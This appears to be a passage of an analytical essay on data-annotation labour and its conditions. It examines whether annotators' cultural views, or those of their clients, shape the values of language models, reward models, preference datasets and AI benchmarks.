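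The figures on pay come from particular workplaces. In 2019 the company in Buenos Aires paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left annotators well below the poverty line in a year when inflation in Argentina reached 53.8%. Annotators on the Venezuelan platforms earned between $15 and $60 a week, about $20 on average. Venezuela's minimum wage was reportedly about $1 a month in March 2021, but that figure mostly reflects the collapse of the currency, so it is a poor guide to whether $20 a week was a decent income.

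The premise has also become less reliable since 2024. AI laboratories now hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists, many of them in rich countries, to write and grade answers in their own fields, usually for far more than these rates. It is unclear what share of all labels they supply, and routine work such as drawing boxes around cars may well still be done in the same places. But an annotator who labels a legal argument may be as WEIRD as the client. The client is also paying for knowledge that its own staff lack, which gives it less reason to overrule the annotator.

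But qualifications don't guarantee this kind of authority. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with ten managers and 12 engineers. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for the car industry. Many were engineering graduates who had expected the job to lead to work on things like self-driving cars, but contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average, and few annotators moved into technical jobs. They described unrealistic deadlines and a target that rose as soon as they reached it.

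### Exploitation, or the best job available?

Smart and colleagues write that economists and machine learning researchers treat annotation as a voluntary exchange, but that a "simple glance" at the conditions shows domination and exploitation. Some annotators' own accounts are more mixed. Nati and her mother had both lost their jobs when the company in Buenos Aires hired Nati. "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated", she told Miceli and Posada. Everyone they interviewed there was satisfied, because earlier jobs had been worse. Rodrigo, in Venezuela, gave up work as an IT consultant because online platforms were the only way he could earn dollars. The annotators in India had pensions and insurance, which platforms rarely provide.

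These accounts are good evidence that many annotators gain from the work, but clients could still be exploiting them, because an exchange can benefit both sides and be unfair. Someone who sells water to a man dying of thirst, in return for everything he owns, saves his life but also takes advantage of him. Showing exploitation in this sense would require a standard for a fair annotation wage, and Smart and colleagues don't propose one.

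Domination is a different charge. It means that one side can do as it likes to the other, and it is easier to support in the case of the platforms. Rodolfo, another of the annotators Miceli and Posada interviewed, said that his platform expelled people even when they had followed the instructions thoroughly. Platforms paid annotators only once their balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and annotators banned before then lost the money. Olivia, who has diabetes and paid for her own insulin, had no other income, so she could hardly threaten to leave.

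By contrast, annotators at the company in Buenos Aires had organised and won fixed salaries and benefits, and in 2019 they were negotiating for remote work and a better health plan. So the charge fits some arrangements much better than others, and it doesn't follow from the nature of annotation. The arrangement also affects the labels, since annotators who could lose their income for disputing an answer have good reason not to.

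### Context, discussion and recorded reasons

Smart and colleagues would like annotators to know more about who wrote a text and what the author meant, to discuss definitions in teams, and to give reasons as well as labels. They do not want clients to replace annotators with models.

Giving annotators information about authors can bring back the original problem. Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, then presented the dialect as a clue to the author's race. That is automated social categorisation, and the clue is unreliable because many African Americans don't always write in African American English and some people who write in it are not African American. Showing annotators the rest of the conversation would avoid this, although they would need more time to read it.

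Discussion among annotators is useful only to the extent that they have the power to change something. The company in Buenos Aires already held team meetings for what it called "criteria alignment", to make sure everyone thought the same way about what the client had asked for. Smart and colleagues have a more open kind of discussion in mind. Munir and colleagues cite work on hate speech in a conflict zone where disagreement reached 71%, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve disagreement that large, because the experts can explain context that a single label leaves out.

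Wikibench, a 2024 system, has tried much of this. Wikipedia editors use it to label edits and argue about doubtful cases in discussion threads. The editors know the context, and their reasons stay on record. Munir and colleagues present it as a way to negotiate what a label means instead of just voting on it. But Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, and no client can ban them or withhold their wages for giving the wrong answer. Somebody would also have to pay annotators for the time they spent talking. When Nati wanted a second person to check the vehicle counts from the petrol station, she already knew the client would not accept the cost.

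## What do these labels do to AI models and to the tests built on them?

Models trained on the labels should lean towards WEIRD views, whoever did the labelling, if clients' categories shape the labels more than annotators' own views do. If annotators' views matter more, models should lean towards the views of people in countries like India, Kenya and the Philippines. Smart and colleagues call this "inverse WEIRD effect" a likely possibility but do not test it. They also cite evidence that language models are already WEIRD, which counts somewhat against a strong inverse effect.

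But a model's WEIRD views could also come from the web, so they wouldn't prove that the clients' views had prevailed. Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that this text tends to reflect the cultures of WEIRD countries. Developers then train the model on example answers, and after that on preference data, which record which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. A model may therefore have WEIRD views before any annotator has seen its output.

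### Whose views do models express?

The older evidence favours the first prediction. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, compared GPT models with people around the world. The models most resembled people in WEIRD countries, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers attributed this pattern to the training text.

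InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, looks like a good test because most of its annotators were not Western. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Its developers wrote that their method aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

A year later, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they found that models tuned on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less. This would be surprising if Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators had passed on the average views of their countries, which are more religious than the United States.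 But contractors who write fluent English may have more in common with American graduates than with most of their compatriots, and a comparison with American polls can't detect a move towards Filipino opinion. OpenAI had also chosen the contractors partly for how often their judgements matched its researchers', so the company's views are hard to separate from the annotators'.

In a later and much larger comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to express different values. Some sets contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with economic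 and physical security. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models.

In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, where surveys of values usually place north-western Europe. The models' range covered only 41% of people's preference scores, and many Americans fell outside it too, so the models resemble one kind of Westerner more than Westerners in general. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and security-minded answers. These differences might arise because models absorb values from the text in each language, although developers may also have used different annotators for each.

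### Telling the causes apart

To find out how much web text, instructions and annotators each contribute, a researcher has to change one and keep the others the same. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) does this for the text. It compares two reward models, which learn from preference data to score answers and then guide a chatbot's training. Both learned from the same preferences, but one was built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. When prompted for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

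When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap narrowed with more preference data, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after that many. So annotators' choices don't easily override the starting model's influence. Meta and Google had already tuned the starting models, but the same difference appeared in versions trained only on text. The experiment therefore shows that the text matters, but not whether it pushes models toward WEIRD or non-WEIRD values, because the contrast between freedom and love doesn't match that divide.

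For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender, then trained copies of the same models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

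Who annotates therefore affects the model, though only by a few points. Ali and colleagues conclude that the client's technical choices affected it even more. For example, keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote. They did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether an annotator's country matters.

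*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why annotators' choices may have little effect. The study tracked models' stances on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during training. Training on example answers changed these stances quickly. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

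Further training on two popular preference datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one training method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points. They argue that the changes were small because the answers in each pair mostly expressed the same values and differed in things like length and tone. To check this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, one common training method raised support for immigration by 53 points, though another hardly changed it.

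This is only indirect evidence about human annotators, because GPT-3.5 had written the answers in WildChat, and in one of the two preference datasets a model had also done the rating. But it suggests that clients can limit annotators' influence without writing any instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model simply generated four answers to a request, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained at least one with traditional values. In the other sets, an annotator who would have preferred such an answer couldn't choose one. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Annotators here are limited to the answers the client's model generates, much as the annotators Miceli and Posada described were limited to the client's categories.

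To test the inverse WEIRD effect directly, researchers could have annotators in, say, Nairobi and Ohio choose between the same varied answers under the same instructions, then train a copy of one model on each group's choices. Repeating the test with stricter instructions would show how much of any difference the client can remove. None of these studies did this. Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues later published, would allow an approximation because it contains choices from annotators in all five countries. But most of them worked in different languages, so any difference between countries could be due to language.

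### Did annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

The best-known possible example of an inverse WEIRD effect is ChatGPT's use of the word "delve". In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT overused the word because workers in Africa had helped to train it, and "delve" is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked this against a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders. This weakens Hern's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since news is not business English. Annotators' English may still have influenced ChatGPT's vocabulary, because many annotators live in India.

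Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether annotators like the words that language models overuse. They compared a Llama model before and after its final training and found that its use of "nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words. They then asked 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts that differed in how many of these overused words they contained. Not counting careless responses, participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

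This only weakly supports the idea. The test that Juzek and Ward used to report the preference as highly significant treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Their other model, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split remains quite possible. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word that had increased the most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

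Even a clear preference for these words would not have shown that the annotators' variety of English was the cause, because the study had no comparison group from the Global North. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and suggest other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and younger people may already have been using these words more. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggests that rushed annotators may judge an unfamiliar text by particular words because that is quicker than judging its content, which could happen in any country.

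Older models also handled other varieties of English poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a strong influence from annotators. Ugwuanyi cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to non-standard varieties with 25% more demeaning content and 9% more comprehension failures than to Standard American English. The "delve" theory has also given some readers a reason to distrust people who use the word. When the investor Paul Graham wrote that it was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school.

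### What a test score measures

A test in which a model agrees with human labels 80% of the time measures its agreement with a particular pool of annotators under particular instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Suppose one model affirms the user's faith and another offers secular comfort. If 70% of one pool and 30% of another prefer the religious answer, the two pools will rank the models in opposite orders without either pool having made a mistake.

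Whether anyone can discover this depends on what the client recorded. Zhang and colleagues compare Community Alignment with two earlier preference datasets, HH and PRISM. Anthropic collected HH to make models helpful and harmless, while PRISM was designed to include a more varied group of people.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt | Can users separate one annotator's choices from another's? |
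|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts | Yes |

A developer who tests a model on HH gets a single score for its agreement with 115 people, and can't tell whether the model suits most of them fairly well or some of them perfectly. With Community Alignment, the developer can score the model separately for each country and check whether a model that does well in the United States also does well in India. But Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so their choices may differ from those of people working under the conditions Miceli and colleagues described.

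Scores by country can still hide differences among the people who live there, and an Indian average, for example, may describe few Indians. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, preferences in every country clustered around a balance between the opposing values, with substantial minorities on all sides. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 tests of how models deal with culture and warns against treating countries as cultures.

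Disagreement among annotators also limits the score a model can get when all their labels are counted. If annotators split 60 to 40 over which of two answers is better, a model that picks one answer can agree with at most 60% of them. It can score 100% only if the client has discarded the minority's labels, for example by majority vote. Such disagreement is common. Ali and colleagues found differing ratings for 85.3% of the answers they collected, although this includes ratings only one point apart on a five-point scale.

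### Whose values do alignment papers mean?

In August 2026 Andrew Smart and five new co-authors read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, to see how researchers describe the values they want AI to follow (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*). Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no group of people whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 gave the number of annotators.

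They also found that 82% of the papers treated preferences as a stand-in for values. That figure is partly a result of how they chose the papers. They started from four influential works, three of which were about training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected others that cited those four. The sample also ends in 2024, before Community Alignment.

The review was itself an annotation project in which two authors labelled each paper, and they sometimes disagreed, as annotators often do. Their average agreement is about 85% according to the text, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70%. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. They agreed only 64% of the time on the size of the annotator pool, which seems a simple factual question, and this was barely more than chance would produce. The text also gives 77% as the share of papers with human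 annotators that did not state the size of the pool. If 29 papers did state it, there would have to be about 126 papers with human annotators, which is more than the whole sample.

So the percentages are rough, but errors of this size are unlikely to reverse the main finding that most of the papers didn't say whose values they meant. Smart and his new co-authors say that measures of agreement assume that annotators are interchangeable, "which we are not".

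### Replacing annotators with models

Some of the 94 papers replaced human annotators with a model judge, an AI model that labels or scores outputs. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans". The papers they cite justify it by describing people as expensive, slow and unreliable about their own preferences. "Discipline and Label" objects to replacing annotators for reasons it describes as social and political, not technical. This objection is compatible with the paper's view that the jobs are exploitative, because someone can want annotators to have better pay and more say without wanting their work to disappear.

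The practical case for model judges is strong. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the values in well over 10,000 answers because human annotators would have cost a great deal. On answers whose values they already knew, it was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the values. Bhatia and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify stances, and agreed with it on 92 of the 100 cases they checked. Model judges also avoid two problems with human annotators, who get tired and can lose wages if they contradict the client.

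A client can also publish the principles that a model judge applies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a written list of principles. Outsiders can object to the list, as they can to published guidelines for annotators, whereas nobody can inspect an annotator's private guess about what the client wants.

But those figures measure accuracy at identifying which values an answer expresses. Deciding which answer is better is different because it depends partly on who is judging. A model judge that always prefers secular answers will repeat that preference however many times it is run, whereas a mixed panel of people would at least reveal a disagreement. Written principles don't fully solve this because the judge still has to interpret them, and the results of Christian and colleagues suggest that its interpretation may depend on which model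 the client chose to build it on. Automation would also remove any inverse WEIRD effect along with the annotators, leaving the client's principles and whatever views the judge had absorbed in training.

A client might try to restore the missing variety by asking a model to answer as, say, a Nigerian woman. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities in a 2025 paper on models that replace human participants. The models' answers could be closer to what outsiders imagined a group would say than to what its members said, and they varied less than the members' answers. One cause is that training text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns a group's views partly from outsiders' descriptions. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) adds that a model tuned on human feedback can't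 be assumed to represent even the average of its training data.

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. Models received the cultural profiles of non-WEIRD populations and took part in economic experiments. Their behaviour varied between profiles and broadly resembled that of the real populations where data existed. However, the models may have learned some published results for such populations in training. The paper recommends the method for generating hypotheses and trying out experiments, where a rough resemblance may be enough, but it is not enough for a client who wants to know whether a post offends Nigerian women.

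All these tests used models that are now well out of date, and current ones may imitate groups better. To find out, a client would have to compare a model's answers with those of people in the group, and so would still need to hire some annotators.
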